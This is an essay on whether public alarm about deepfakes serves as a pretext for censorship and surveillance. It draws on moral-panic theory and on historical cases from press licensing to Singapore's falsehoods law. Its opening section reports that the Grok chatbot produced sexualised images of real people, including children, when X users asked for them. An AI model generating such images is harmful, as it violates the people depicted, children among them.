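# Deepfake moral panics: does alarm about synthetic media serve censorship and surveillance?

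## What is the claim that deepfake alarm serves censorship and surveillance?

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. Newspapers began writing about deepfakes early in 2018, after an app made it easy to put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. Since then, legislators in many countries have banned some kinds of deepfake, set platforms deadlines for removing them, and begun to require labels on AI-generated content. Civil-liberties groups, some scholars and some AI companies think the warnings behind these measures overstate the danger, and that governments use them to censor lawful speech or to find out who is speaking.

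Elon Musk made the accusation bluntly in January 2026, when X, the social network he owns, faced the threat of a shutdown in Britain. X users had asked Grok, a chatbot from his AI company xAI, for sexualised pictures of real people, including children, and Grok had produced them. On 9 January Musk posted "They want any excuse for censorship", which LADbible reproduced and which drew headlines such as STV News' *Musk claims outcry over Grok deepfakes is an 'excuse for censorship'*. By 12 January Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, had opened a formal investigation of X, and Nolan (2026), in *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes*, predicted a dispute over free speech between Britain and the United States. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact answered Musk on 15 January with *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* (2026), which reserved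 the word censorship for cases like Iran's internet blackout during protests and called the Grok affair a matter of public safety. In his post, Musk accused his critics of wanting a pretext for censorship but left open whether the pictures hurt anyone.

Synthetic media is a wider term than deepfake. It covers any image, video, audio or text that AI produces, whether or not it shows a real person or deceives anyone. A computer-generated cornfield in a campaign advertisement is synthetic media but not a deepfake, while a cloned voice confessing to a crime the speaker never committed is both. Writers define deepfakes differently. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, counts any video that comes from both a recording device and a deep-learning system, and accepts that this includes a photograph from a camera with AI autofocus. Others reserve the word for material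 intended to deceive, which he points out would exclude the most famous example, a video of Barack Obama that the director Jordan Peele made in 2018 as a warning. The definition matters once it is written into law. According to *Deepfakes, democracy, and the perils of regulating new communications technologies*, by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, some American state bills define "deepfake" so loosely that they cover edits made without AI, or pictures in which nobody is identifiable.

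### Moral panic

Critics of deepfake laws often describe the alarm as a moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the threat, usually with a group or technology cast as the villain. The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the phrase its academic meaning in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to the Mods and Rockers, youth groups whose followers caused disturbances in seaside towns in the 1960s. In the pattern he described, a condition or group comes to be seen as a threat to society's values. The press stereotypes it, editors, bishops and politicians denounce it, and experts offer diagnoses and remedies. The trouble then fades, goes out of sight or gets worse. Some panics survive only in folklore, while others lead to new laws.

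In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned this into a checklist, which *On the concept of moral panic* (Garland, 2008) summarises. A panic involves concern (some conduct makes people anxious), hostility (they treat those responsible as "folk devils"), consensus (the reaction is broad and unified), disproportion (the reaction exaggerates the conduct or the threat) and volatility (the panic starts suddenly and can end just as fast).

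Deepfake alarm meets some criteria on the checklist better than others. Concern is easy to show. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 63% of American adults said that altered videos and images cause a great deal of confusion about current events. A suitable villain is harder to find. Cohen thought that a successful panic needs a soft target with little power, but deepfake stories tend to blame foreign governments and rich companies. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) raises a similar difficulty about alarm over AI in general, where the loudest warnings of catastrophe come from the heads of AI laboratories and the villain is an imagined version of their own product. Consensus has never been complete, as Musk's post shows, and the alarm has lasted eight years, so it is hardly volatile. Most of the argument is therefore about whether the alarm is disproportionate.

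The link from panic to state power comes from another book, *Policing the Crisis* (1978), in which Stuart Hall and colleagues examined the fear of "mugging" in 1970s England. Police chiefs, judges, politicians and editors described the threat in nearly identical terms, and the media reported sudden increases greater than a sober reading would support. Hall and his colleagues argued that such episodes lead the public to support "increasingly coercive measures on the part of the state". Garland gives a later example. In February 2007, after shootings in Britain had killed five people, London's police commissioner asked for new powers and for mandatory prison sentences for young people who carried guns. Police figures showed murder and gun crime falling at the time.

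In *Social media and moral panics*, Walsh (2020) writes that fears about new platforms have often ended in attempts to increase surveillance and censorship of them. He calls such panics an "alibi" for people who want to reassert their own values. During the English riots of 2011, for instance, journalists and politicians blamed "mobs" on BlackBerry and Twitter. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) finds the same cycle in much older worries about cheap magazines.

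### Objections to the concept

Calling a reaction excessive requires some idea of what would have been enough. The Prague political scientist Slačálek concludes in *Morální panika a její kritici*, a review of the debate, that science cannot determine due proportion at all. For Cohen, an alarm is exaggerated if it overstates a problem compared with more reliable sources, or compared with other problems that are more serious. Aguerri, Gatti and Jiménez (2025) concede in *Moral panics in social media times* that surveys and crime registers are social products too, but argue that they still provide non-arbitrary grounds for judgement.

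This reply only partly works for deepfakes. An investigator can compare the headlines with complaints, prosecutions and bank losses. But a large share of the alarm has consisted of predictions, which can't be checked this way until the predicted date arrives.

There is also a moral objection, because calling a reaction a panic can sound like telling the people who were hurt that nothing happened to them. Cohen knew that liberals and radicals were accused of using the label to avoid taking public anxieties seriously, and he insisted that it does not imply the problem is imaginary. The British scare over satanic ritual abuse in the early 1990s shows that a panic can overlap with a real problem. Garland judges that the scare was, by all appearances, a delusion, and notes that people were still in prison because of it, but child abuse itself was real throughout. Aguerri and colleagues add that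 the comparison is between events, including the victims' own accounts, and the media's images of them. Cohen also allowed for "good moral panics", in which outrage breaks through denial. Aguerri and colleagues give the example of feminism, which exposed forms of abuse that had stayed hidden.

That defence preserves the concept of moral panic but makes it much less useful to Musk. One woman told the BBC that Grok had generated sexualised photographs of her as a child, and her complaint is valid whatever British ministers' motives were. Garland similarly warns against attributing to panic what was a rational reaction to a real problem, though he admits that the two are often hard to separate.

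Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton objected in 1995 that Cohen's model assumes a uniform press. They argued that folk devils can fight back when there are many outlets. Walsh replies that social media have made matters worse, because platforms reward outrage and let ordinary users start panics. The Grok affair seems to support McRobbie and Thornton, since the accused owned the platform on which he answered. Goode still finds the concept useful and cites the 1960s scare over LSD, which involved sensational anecdotes and false claims.

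### How journalists and academics wrote about deepfakes

Newspaper coverage offers the most direct evidence on whether the early alarm ran ahead of events. For *Conjecturing fearful futures*, Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson (2021) searched the Nexis UK database for English-language stories of at least 500 words, published from January 2018 to the start of July 2019, that mentioned deepfakes three or more times. They found 648 and kept 387 after removing duplicates, press releases, student papers and irrelevant items. Of these, 226 came from American outlets and 71 from British ones. Both researchers read the stories closely several times and coded them by theme.

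Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson found that the press wrote mostly about things that had not happened. In October 2018 the Daily Star said the "point of no return for world" was two years away. A Guardian writer accused deepfake developers of working, knowingly or not, to destroy liberal democracy. Lacking real examples, reporters invented detailed scenes, which the researchers call "conjectured specificity". The Times of London imagined a fake recording of Donald Trump authorising a nuclear strike on North Korea. At a hearing in June 2019, Adam Schiff, who chaired the US House intelligence committee, described a hypothetical deepfake of a candidate taking a bribe. Some newsrooms had few real political deepfakes to report on, so they made their own. The Mail on Sunday produced a video of the actress Emma Thompson promoting Brexit, which she opposed. An earlier study of 18 years of Israeli headlines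 had found that journalists seldom speculate so freely. Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson conclude that the press had generated a moral panic about something that could happen but had not.

This is good evidence that the coverage exaggerated the political threat, but much weaker evidence about deepfakes in general, because the researchers set aside pornographic deepfakes, which were the abuse already happening. The coverage they studied began with a Reddit group sharing an app for fake pornography and ended with a "deepnude" app that undressed women in photographs. The study also does not show that the state gained much. It presents journalism as the institution that benefits, because the stories kept offering professional fact-checking as a cure, alongside detection software, warier readers and more responsible platforms. Newspapers seem to have exaggerated for their own reasons, and nothing in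 the study suggests that governments prompted them.

Other studies of press coverage found sexual and political alarm side by side. Gosse and Burkell, two media researchers in Canada, identified four complaints in the news, which received unequal emphasis: that deepfakes are too easy to make and spread, that they create false beliefs, that they undermine politics, and that they put people into sexual images without consent. *Whose dystopia is it anyway?*, by Yadlin-Segal and Oppenheim, found journalists around the world describing both a loss of shared reality and the harassment of women, and traced the regulation associated with each. Later coverage could draw on actual cases. *Artificial intelligence, deepfakes, and wars* (Ahmad, Arif and colleagues, 2026) examined 308 articles from 19 newspapers in 19 countries on deepfakes in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The culprits in those articles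 were states, technology companies, criminal networks and propagandists, and the proposed solutions regularly included regulation.

Academics were not much more careful than reporters. *What Is So Deep About Deepfakes?* (Twomey, Ching and colleagues, 2025) analysed the themes of 102 papers published from 2017 to 2023 in law, politics, entertainment and other fields. It questions how accessible and believable deepfakes were, and finds that writers who mix them up with other faked media get confused about what is new. The technology's supposed benefits lacked research evidence too. The doubt about accessibility is weaker now, because by January 2026 a user of X could make a convincing deepfake by typing a request to a chatbot. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, went through 2,004 papers and found 22 with evidence on whether deepfakes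 manipulate the people who see them.

The best argument for alarm in this literature comes from the philosopher Regina Rini, who holds that recordings act as a backstop for what people tell one another. A recording can settle a dispute without anyone having to trust the person who made it, and the chance that one exists gives speakers a reason to be truthful. If viewers must first decide whether to trust the maker, a video becomes one more piece of testimony, and the backstop fails even if few deepfakes ever circulate. Habgood-Coote thinks this misdescribes how recordings worked. He argues that viewers always relied on the shared practice of photographers, editors and publishers, and he quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who says digital editing did not destroy trust in photographs because newsrooms punish manipulation as unprofessional. Habgood-Coote does not conclude that deepfakes are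 harmless, only that they belong to an older and more general problem of enforcing norms. His reply is convincing for newspapers but less so for anonymous accounts, because no profession can expel them.

### The measures and the people who object to them

The disputed laws are of three kinds. Takedown and speech rules ban certain deepfakes or require platforms to remove content within a set time after a complaint or an official order. Controls on AI models ban nudification tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude or sexualised image, or require official permission before a company releases a model. Signing and labelling rules require a file to carry a mark of its origin, such as a visible notice, a hidden watermark, or a cryptographic signature that lets anyone check who or what vouched for the file. Takedown rules draw most of the censorship charges, and signing draws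 most of the surveillance charges because a signature that identifies where a file came from may also identify its author.

Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warn that platforms facing a removal deadline will delete lawful posts to be safe. Free-speech organisations such as FIRE make constitutional arguments. FIRE calls "speculative doomsday scenarios" a poor basis for censorship and notes that in 1858 a critic complained that the telegraph was "too fast for the truth". Libertarian and limited-government think tanks add that the problem is old. Feeney (2021), in *Deepfake Laws Risk Creating More Problems Than They Solve*, written for a Federalist Society project, opposes compulsory labels because bad actors will remove them, but welcomes a narrow Virginia law against sharing deepfake pornography to coerce or harass. Media scholars such as Walsh provide the theory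 behind the argument. Some AI companies, including xAI through its owner, use the argument to defend themselves and have an obvious interest in doing so.

### Pretext or misuse

These critics make two different claims. The strong claim is that the alarm is a pretext for measures adopted for other reasons. Musk makes this claim in his post. The weak claim is that people are sincerely alarmed, but the powers they create are then misused. FIRE mostly makes the weak claim. It grants that concern about deepfakes is reasonable, but objects that a government could easily turn a legal exception for misinformation against its critics.

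Showing that the alarm is a pretext requires evidence of what officials wanted, such as a draft law that predates the alarm or a ministry that neglects the victims it claimed to be acting for. The weak claim requires only a record of what officials and platforms did with the power, so good intentions don't refute it.

Moral panic theory is closer to the weak claim than people who use the term "moral panic" may realise. Hall's account does not require the police chiefs and editors to have been lying. Garland allows for engineered panics, citing the Zinoviev letter, a forgery that helped to stir up fear of communism in Britain before the 1924 election, but he also describes spontaneous ones, like the reaction to the Mods and Rockers. The size of a harm does not show a government's motive either, because a government can exploit a grave harm to get a power it already wanted or overreact in good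 faith to a small one.

Four questions help to sort the cases.

1. Is the harm as large as the warnings say? This calls for counts of victims, losses or changed votes, compared with what the warnings predicted. Where the harm is that large, "panic" is the wrong word, though the law may still be a bad one.
2. Did the warnings bring the measure about? Garland passes on the criminologist Paul Rock's complaint that writers on moral panics rarely show that the anxieties they describe caused anything. A rule that legislators had planned before anyone worried about deepfakes owes little to the alarm.
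3. Does the measure reach beyond the harm? The answer lies in the text: how it defines a deepfake, whether it exempts satire, how long a platform has to check a complaint.
4. Has it been used against lawful speech or to identify people? Here the evidence is enforcement, meaning who received orders and over which posts. Fear of prosecution can silence people before any case reaches a court, so an empty record does not clear a law, but it proves less than a list of deleted posts.

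The weak claim holds where warnings about deepfakes led to a measure that covers more than the harm, and officials or platforms have used that measure against lawful speech or to unmask a speaker. The strong claim also needs evidence of motive, which a low number of victims does not provide.

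## Has the same claim been made about earlier technologies, and was it right?

The poet John Milton argued in *Areopagitica* (1644) that the stated reasons for banning printing without official approval were a pretext. Later critics said the same, or something close to it, about film licences, government plans for encryption, a ban on internet indecency and laws on "fake news". They were right more often about how officials used a power than about why legislators created it.

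### Press licensing, 1643 to 1695

The Star Chamber, a royal court, policed English printing until Parliament abolished it in 1641. The number of publications then rose sharply. George Thomason, a London bookseller who collected whatever came out, kept about two dozen items from 1640 and nearly 2,000 from 1642. The same Parliament soon began to suppress publications with opposing political and religious views, as Rohde (2022) notes in *The Endless Struggle Between Censorship and Free Speech*. Its order of 14 June 1643, which Fordham University reproduces, required a licence before printing, and members justified it by pointing to the many "false forged, scandalous, seditious, libellous" papers. They gave the Stationers' Company, the guild of London printers and booksellers, the power to search for unlicensed presses and arrest authors.

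Members of Parliament had reason to worry. England was in a civil war, and after the Irish rebellion of 1641 London pamphleteers had claimed that many times more Protestants were murdered than historians now accept.

According to Bridwell Library's *Milton, Areopagitica*, church authorities had kept Milton from getting a licence for an essay in favour of divorce. He published his protest, *Areopagitica*, without one. People remember it for the argument that truth will beat falsehood in an open contest, but Milton also suspected "the fraud of some old patentees and monopolizers" in the book trade, who he thought had talked Parliament into the licensing order to protect their business. The Stationers had in fact petitioned for regulation in April 1643. Milton added that licensing did not work, since a royalist newspaper still reached London every week.

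Milton was less of a libertarian than people who quote him often assume. He would not have tolerated Catholic books, and he thought the authorities could burn a harmful book after publication. He also praised an earlier order that required printers to register their own name or the author's. He objected to having to ask permission to publish, but not to rules that made publishers traceable.

Parliament put press licensing into a statute in 1662. The following year Roger L'Estrange, the Crown's surveyor of the press, raided the printer John Twyn and found him printing a book that justified rebellion. Twyn refused to name its author, and in 1664 the Crown executed him for treason. When the Commons let the statute lapse in 1695, members complained mainly about the Stationers' Company's monopoly and the nuisance to trade. Few argued for a free press, and governments went on prosecuting authors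 for seditious libel.

### The Cinematograph Act 1909

Parliament passed the Cinematograph Act to prevent fires. Early film stock was cellulose nitrate, which burns fast and is very hard to put out. In May 1897, a fire that began at a film show in a Paris charity bazaar had killed more than 120 people. According to Terra Media's *The Cinematograph Act 1909*, public film shows could be held only on licensed premises, and county councils granted the licences for up to a year. Councils could attach conditions to the licences, and the Act did not require those conditions to concern fire.

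The London County Council immediately used this power to forbid cinemas to open on Sundays. A cinema company in Bermondsey argued that Sunday closing had nothing to do with safety, but lost in 1910. After that, councils could attach conditions about the films themselves. The London council banned a film featuring Jack Johnson, the African American boxer, according to EBSCO's *Cinematograph Act*. In 1912 the industry created its own censor in response, the British Board of Film Censors, and councils then made the board's approval a condition of the licence. The Journal reports that Dublin's public health committee proposed such a condition in January 1914. Kemp (2013) found that Bedfordshire councillors were still threatening in 1957 to revoke the licences of managers who let children into adult films.

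The board's censorship was political as well as moral. From 1926 to 1954 it refused to pass *Battleship Potemkin*, Sergei Eisenstein's film about a 1905 naval mutiny.

The Independent calls the history of the Act "a classic case of mission creep", and that seems right. Nothing in the record suggests that ministers had censorship in mind in 1909. The fire hazard was as bad as they said, but the Act led to a censorship system because its licensing power was loosely worded and local politicians had other worries about cinemas. In the 1930s left-wing film groups could still show *Potemkin* on 16mm stock, which did not burn easily and so fell outside the Act.

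### Digitally retouched photographs

Newspapers worried about fake photographs as early as the nineteenth century. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold portraits that appeared to show sitters with their dead relatives, the New York World asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" The worry returned when magazines bought computers that could retouch a picture without trace. *Photographs that lie* (Lasica, 1989) quoted the director of photography at the Sacramento Bee, who thought photographs might no longer serve as a record of fact in three or four years. A computer graphics consultant imagined the KGB broadcasting news of a nuclear attack, read by a synthetic version of the American news anchor Dan Rather.

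Lasica also cited real cases. National Geographic moved a pyramid at Giza to fit its cover. A New Jersey newspaper removed a man from a news photograph and filled the space with cloned wall, and the Orange County Register turned the sky smog-free blue in every outdoor picture of the 1984 Olympics. The equipment cost between $300,000 and $2 million, so only large publishers could afford it. But Lasica pointed out that similar software already ran on an $8,000 personal computer.

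Editors dealt with the problem themselves. In a 1990 memorandum reprinted by Nieman Reports, the Associated Press told its staff that it "does not alter photographs". Goldberg (2016), then editor of National Geographic, promised in *How We Spot Altered Pictures* that the magazine would never again move the pyramids in a photograph. Courts kept admitting photographs that a witness could vouch for. So the prediction failed, partly because of the newsroom discipline that Lopes pointed to, which does not bind anonymous accounts.

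One statute did follow, and free-speech writers seldom mention it when they tell this story. In 1996 the US Congress extended the law on child pornography to computer-made images that only "appear to be" of children. The Supreme Court struck that part down in 2002 because it covered images made without abusing any child, including scenes in serious films. Congress had also banned altering innocent pictures of real, identifiable children into sexual ones. The challengers did not contest that ban, and it survived. It is probably the closest ancestor of today's laws on intimate deepfakes, meaning sexual or nude deepfakes made without the subject's consent.

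### Tracking dots in colour printers

In the 1980s, Xerox wanted to reassure governments that its colour copiers would not be used for forgery, so its engineers designed the machines to print a pattern of tiny, almost invisible yellow dots on each page. Other manufacturers did the same. The companies did not tell their customers, and the public learned of the dots only in 2004, when a Xerox researcher described them to PC World magazine. A year later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation decoded the dots from one Xerox series and found that they recorded the date and time of printing and the machine's serial number.

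Hardly anyone knew that colour printouts were being marked, so there was no panic, and no legislature voted on the measure. Central banks and police had a plausible worry about forged banknotes. Companies responded privately with a system that marked every colour leaflet as well as every forged bill, which was far more than the problem required.

There is little evidence that anyone used the dots against a speaker. People cite the case of Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency who leaked a classified report to the news site The Intercept in 2017. The site published scans with the dots still on them, and outside researchers used them to identify the date and the printer. But the FBI's account of how it found her does not depend on the dots. An internal audit showed that six people had printed the report, and only Winner had emailed The Intercept from her work computer.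 Her case therefore doesn't demonstrate that the dots caught her, but people who fear that signing systems will expose the makers of a file can fairly cite the dots as proof that such a tool may go unannounced for twenty years.

### Encryption and the Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones that the National Security Agency had designed. By then, ordinary software could scramble messages so thoroughly that a wiretap was useless. Clipper would keep calls private from everyone except the government. Each chip had its own key. The government would split a copy between two agencies, and investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves and listen. Officials said the scheme was voluntary.

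Timothy May, a retired Intel physicist who helped found the cypherpunks, a group of privacy activists and programmers, thought that anyone who wanted to weaken private communication would invoke terrorists, drug dealers, money launderers or paedophiles. He called these the "Four Horsemen of the Infocalypse".

The warnings about encryption described real threats but exaggerated their scale. Ramzi Yousef, who plotted to blow up airliners over the Pacific, kept encrypted files on his laptop, and Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, encrypted its records. Most American wiretaps in those years did concern drugs. But in 2000, the first year for which the federal courts published figures, police encountered encryption in only 22 of more than a thousand wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the plain text. In 1996 a committee of the US National Research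 Council had already concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, even counting its effects on police work.

Documents that the Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained in 1995 show that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Justice Department had told the White House that a scheme like Clipper would work only if the law required it in every encryption product. Calling it "voluntary" was therefore misleading. Even so, officials had the same aim in private that they had announced in public, which was to preserve wiretapping. They seriously misled the public about how far they would have to go, but their stated reason was not a pretext.

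The plan collapsed without a court ruling. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80% of Americans opposed it once they heard what it was. That summer Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could encrypt their calls with the chip while locking the police out. Almost nobody bought the phones. Export controls on encryption did more damage to speech. Federal prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann, the author of the free encryption program PGP, for three years after copies spread abroad, then dropped the case. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because he would have needed a licence to publish his own encryption code, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech. The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000.

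### Internet pornography and the Communications Decency Act

Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, published an article on online pornography in the Georgetown Law Journal in June 1995. Time put the story on its cover with the word "Cyberporn". Rimm said he had surveyed 917,410 sexually explicit items. Time reported that 83.5% of the pictures on Usenet, the internet's main system of discussion groups, were pornographic.

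Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak, professors at Vanderbilt University, identified serious flaws in Rimm's article within days. Most of the 917,410 items came from private bulletin boards that adults dialled into and paid for by credit card, so they were not on the internet. The 83.5% figure came from a small set of groups that existed for posting images. By Rimm's own figures, pornographic images made up less than 0.5% of internet traffic. Student editors had accepted the article without outside review. Three weeks later, Time conceded the main criticisms.

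The push for the Communications Decency Act began before this bogus study appeared, though people often describe the Act as its product. Senator James Exon introduced his bill in February 1995 and won over colleagues by showing them a blue binder of pictures from the internet. The Senate passed the bill 84 to 16 on 14 June, before Time's cover appeared. Another senator then read from the article in the chamber, and it may have helped in the later negotiations with the House. The alarm behind the Act looks sincere.

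The Act made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to send "indecent" material to anyone under 18 or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. Judges blocked these provisions almost immediately, and the Supreme Court struck them down in *Reno v. ACLU* in June 1997. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out that a parent could go to prison for emailing birth-control advice to a 17-year-old at college. The plaintiffs included groups that published information about AIDS and prison rape. Section 230, which nobody challenged, is now the best-known part of the law. It protects platforms from liability for most of what their users post.

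Children did come across pornography online, though the trial court in *Reno* had thought they were unlikely to do so by accident. When David Finkelhor and colleagues at the University of New Hampshire surveyed internet users aged 10 to 17 in 1999 and 2000, a quarter said they had seen unwanted sexual pictures in the past year. Most of them said it had not upset them much. Orben (2020) warned in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* that a British plan to verify the ages of pornography users would create databases of extremely sensitive information about who they were. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages. The risk of identifying users, which was minor in 1996, is now the main objection to age checks.

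### "Fake news" laws in Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia passed its Anti-Fake News Act in April 2018, weeks before an election. It allowed up to six years in prison for spreading news that was "wholly or partly false", in any form, including visuals and audio recordings. At the time, Prime Minister Najib Razak faced allegations that billions of dollars had gone missing from a state investment fund, 1MDB. A deputy minister, Jailani Johari, had said that March that any information about the fund that the government had not verified counted as fake news.

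That is unusually clear evidence of motive. The reporting on 1MDB was substantially true, and in 2020 a court convicted Najib over money from a former subsidiary of the fund. The first person jailed under the Act was a Danish visitor who posted a video accusing the police of responding slowly to a shooting. The police also investigated Mahathir Mohamad, the opposition leader, for saying that someone had sabotaged his plane. Mahathir won the election in May. His coalition repealed the Act in 2019, after the upper house blocked its first attempt. A later government brought back a similar offence by emergency decree for part of 2021.

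Singapore took longer and wrote a more careful law. A parliamentary committee held hearings in 2018, much of which concerned foreign interference in other countries' elections, and the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act took effect in October 2019. Any minister can decide that a statement is false and that the public interest requires action. Usually the minister orders the author or platform to attach a correction, and the original stays up. Anyone who disagrees must ask the minister to reconsider before going to court. The government had not needed this power in 2016, when it used sedition law to jail the editors of a website that had invented a story to stir up hostility toward foreigners.

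The first four orders under the Act, in November and December 2019, went to an opposition party member, an anti-government website, the opposition Singapore Democratic Party and the leader of another opposition party. S. Iswaran, the communications minister, called this a coincidence. Ministers then used the Act many times against false claims about Covid-19, the kind of case they had described when they asked for the law. They have not published anything like Johari's remark, so the strong claim is harder to prove against Singapore than against Malaysia, but the first four orders are enough to support the weak claim.

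### Theories of the recurring panic

Thierer (2013) is one of several writers who have turned histories like these into general theories. He wrote *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia. He defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technology, especially when young people use it. In the argument he analyses, someone describes a frightening situation, claims that it will happen if we allow some activity, and concludes that we must stop the activity. Thierer replies that the evidence for the link may be poor, that other causes may be at work, and that people react differently to the same material. He adds that even a real effect does not justify a ban if education or filtering would do.

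He also describes who gains from fear. Advocacy groups use it to raise money, and the media sell it. Parents suffer from what Finkelhor, who ran the survey of young internet users, calls "juvenoia", an exaggerated anxiety about how social change affects the young.

The theory describes the Communications Decency Act very well, but it explains little about the Cinematograph Act or the printer dots, which came about without a panic. One of Thierer's examples also looks weaker now. He criticised talk of a "digital Pearl Harbor" as threat inflation, but in 2017 the NotPetya malware did about $10 billion of damage worldwide, by the White House's estimate. That fell short of a Pearl Harbor, but it showed that the threat was real. His last objection holds up best, because it applies whether the harm is large or small.

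Jacob Mchangama, a Danish lawyer who runs the Future of Free Speech centre at Vanderbilt University, attributes such panics to people in power. He took the term "elite panic" from research on disasters, where it describes officials who fear a mob that never forms. He argues that whenever a technology widens public debate, traditional gatekeepers worry about a fickle and uneducated public getting information without their mediation. *Elite Panic and the Push to Regulate "Misinformation"* (Mchangama and Kosseff, 2026) applies this argument to the 2024 elections, when Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared political deepfakes to "an atomic bomb". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likewise sees little difference between the alarm over AI misinformation and earlier panics about giving ordinary people a voice.

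Press licensing fits this account, and so do the laws in Malaysia and Singapore. Clipper fits only partly, because officials were alarmed but computer companies and many members of Congress opposed them. Fear of internet pornography was as common among parents as among senators. More fundamentally, the theory explains who is afraid and why they might be biased, but not whether they are mistaken, since a gatekeeper can have a selfish reason to warn of a real danger.

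Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, offers the least partisan version. She describes a cycle in which people begin to worry about a new technology, politicians take up the worry and ask scientists to investigate, and the scientists start from nothing because they have no theory to carry over from the last technology. A newer technology arrives before they can finish. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half the children she studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and compared their listening to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for delinquency and helped bring about legal restrictions on them. Researchers have since asked nearly the same questions about television, video games and social media.

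Orben writes that evidence did not settle the concern in any of these cases, and that society moved on to the next technology. This weakens the case of people who cite her to dismiss new fears. Techdirt's *Free Speech Experts* makes the popular argument that every generation has its panic and the evidence eventually catches up each time. If Orben is right, that is mostly untrue. The old fears look silly because they faded, which is a weaker reason to dismiss them than disproof would be.

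### Choosing the cases

Writers who argue from history choose which examples to use. FIRE compares deepfakes to the telegraph, Orson Welles's 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds* and Photoshop in 1990, three cases in which the fears now look foolish. Later historians found that newspapers, which were losing advertising to radio, had greatly exaggerated how many listeners panicked during the Welles broadcast. No censorship law followed it.

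Someone arguing that such alarm is justified could cite Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines, a private station that began broadcasting in Rwanda in 1993. Its presenters called Tutsis cockroaches and, during the 1994 genocide, read out names and hiding places. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers, wanted the station jammed. Pentagon officials advised against this because of the cost and the legal difficulties, including free speech. An international court later convicted two of the station's founders. In this case the people who raised the alarm were right, and governments gave too much weight to the arguments against acting.

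Researchers have tried to count false alarms systematically in at least one field, health and environmental regulation. For the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which someone had alleged that regulators overreacted to a risk. They found that only four were regulatory false alarms: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. Many of the others were real risks or still undecided. Another chapter describes the opposite error with leaded petrol, which experts warned about in 1925 but which stayed on sale for most of the century.

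Critics think the count of false alarms was rigged by its definitions. A commentary carried by the Cambridge Network objects that an alarm counted as false only if regulators had acted on it and the researchers judged, with high confidence, that the risk was low. Alarms that campaigners still believed in could hardly qualify. The complaint is fair, and it would apply equally to a list of technology panics drawn up by free-speech advocates. Chemicals also differ from speech, because scientists can eventually measure what lead does to a child but have no equivalent test for what a false pamphlet does to a country.

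Orben has since moved further from the "it's only a panic" reading. In *Science*, she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argued that technology companies put products in front of billions of people, withhold the data that researchers need, and then cite the lack of evidence to resist regulation. Matias, quoted by the University of Cambridge, said the firms' executives follow the example of the oil and chemical industries. He and Orben want governments to start testing remedies with less evidence than they now require. People who call an alarm unproven may therefore have helped to keep it unproven, which is a reason for caution when Musk calls the outcry over Grok an excuse for censorship.

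The history of earlier alarms gives sceptics a reason to ask for evidence early, but no more than that. Even if every alarm about novels, radio and comics had been false, we could conclude little about a program that turns a schoolgirl's photograph into a fake nude, because none of those media could be used that way. The cases here are also not a random sample, since most are famous because somebody fought over censorship or surveillance, so they will overstate how often alarm leads to either.

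These cases suggest that whether an alarm was justified did little to predict abuse. Councils used the fire licence to ban films even though cinema fires were a real danger. The Rimm study was nonsense, but the law it became attached to silenced few people, because judges stopped it before prosecutors could use it. How broadly legislators drew the power mattered more, as did whether a judge, or a public that refused to buy the product, could block it in time. Singapore's ministers faced no such check before they issued an order.

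| Case | Was the harm as large as the warnings? | Did the warnings bring the measure about? | Did it reach beyond the harm? | Was it used against lawful speech or to identify people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press licensing, England, 1643–1695 | Partly: false and seditious pamphlets were common in wartime | Yes, with lobbying by the booksellers' guild | Yes: it covered all printing | Yes: refusals of licences, raids on printers, pressure to name authors |
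| Cinematograph Act, UK, 1909 | Yes, for fire | Yes | Yes, once judges allowed conditions unrelated to safety | Yes: bans on films for their content |
| Retouched photographs, 1980s–1990s | No: photographs kept their value as evidence | Mostly newsroom rules, and one US statute in 1996 | Partly: the Supreme Court struck down the excess | Little sign of it |
| Printer tracking dots, from the 1980s | Unclear: the fear was of forged banknotes | Yes, but in private | Yes: the dots went on every colour page | They can identify a printer; the best-known leak case did not depend on them |
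| Clipper chip, US, 1993 | No: encryption seldom blocked wiretaps at the time | Yes, from police and intelligence agencies | Yes: a key to every user's calls | No, because it failed; export controls did restrict the publication of code |
| Communications Decency Act, US, 1996 | Partly: children did see pornography, but the Rimm figures were wrong | Yes, though the Senate voted before the Rimm study appeared | Yes: it covered health information and ordinary frankness | Barely: courts blocked it |
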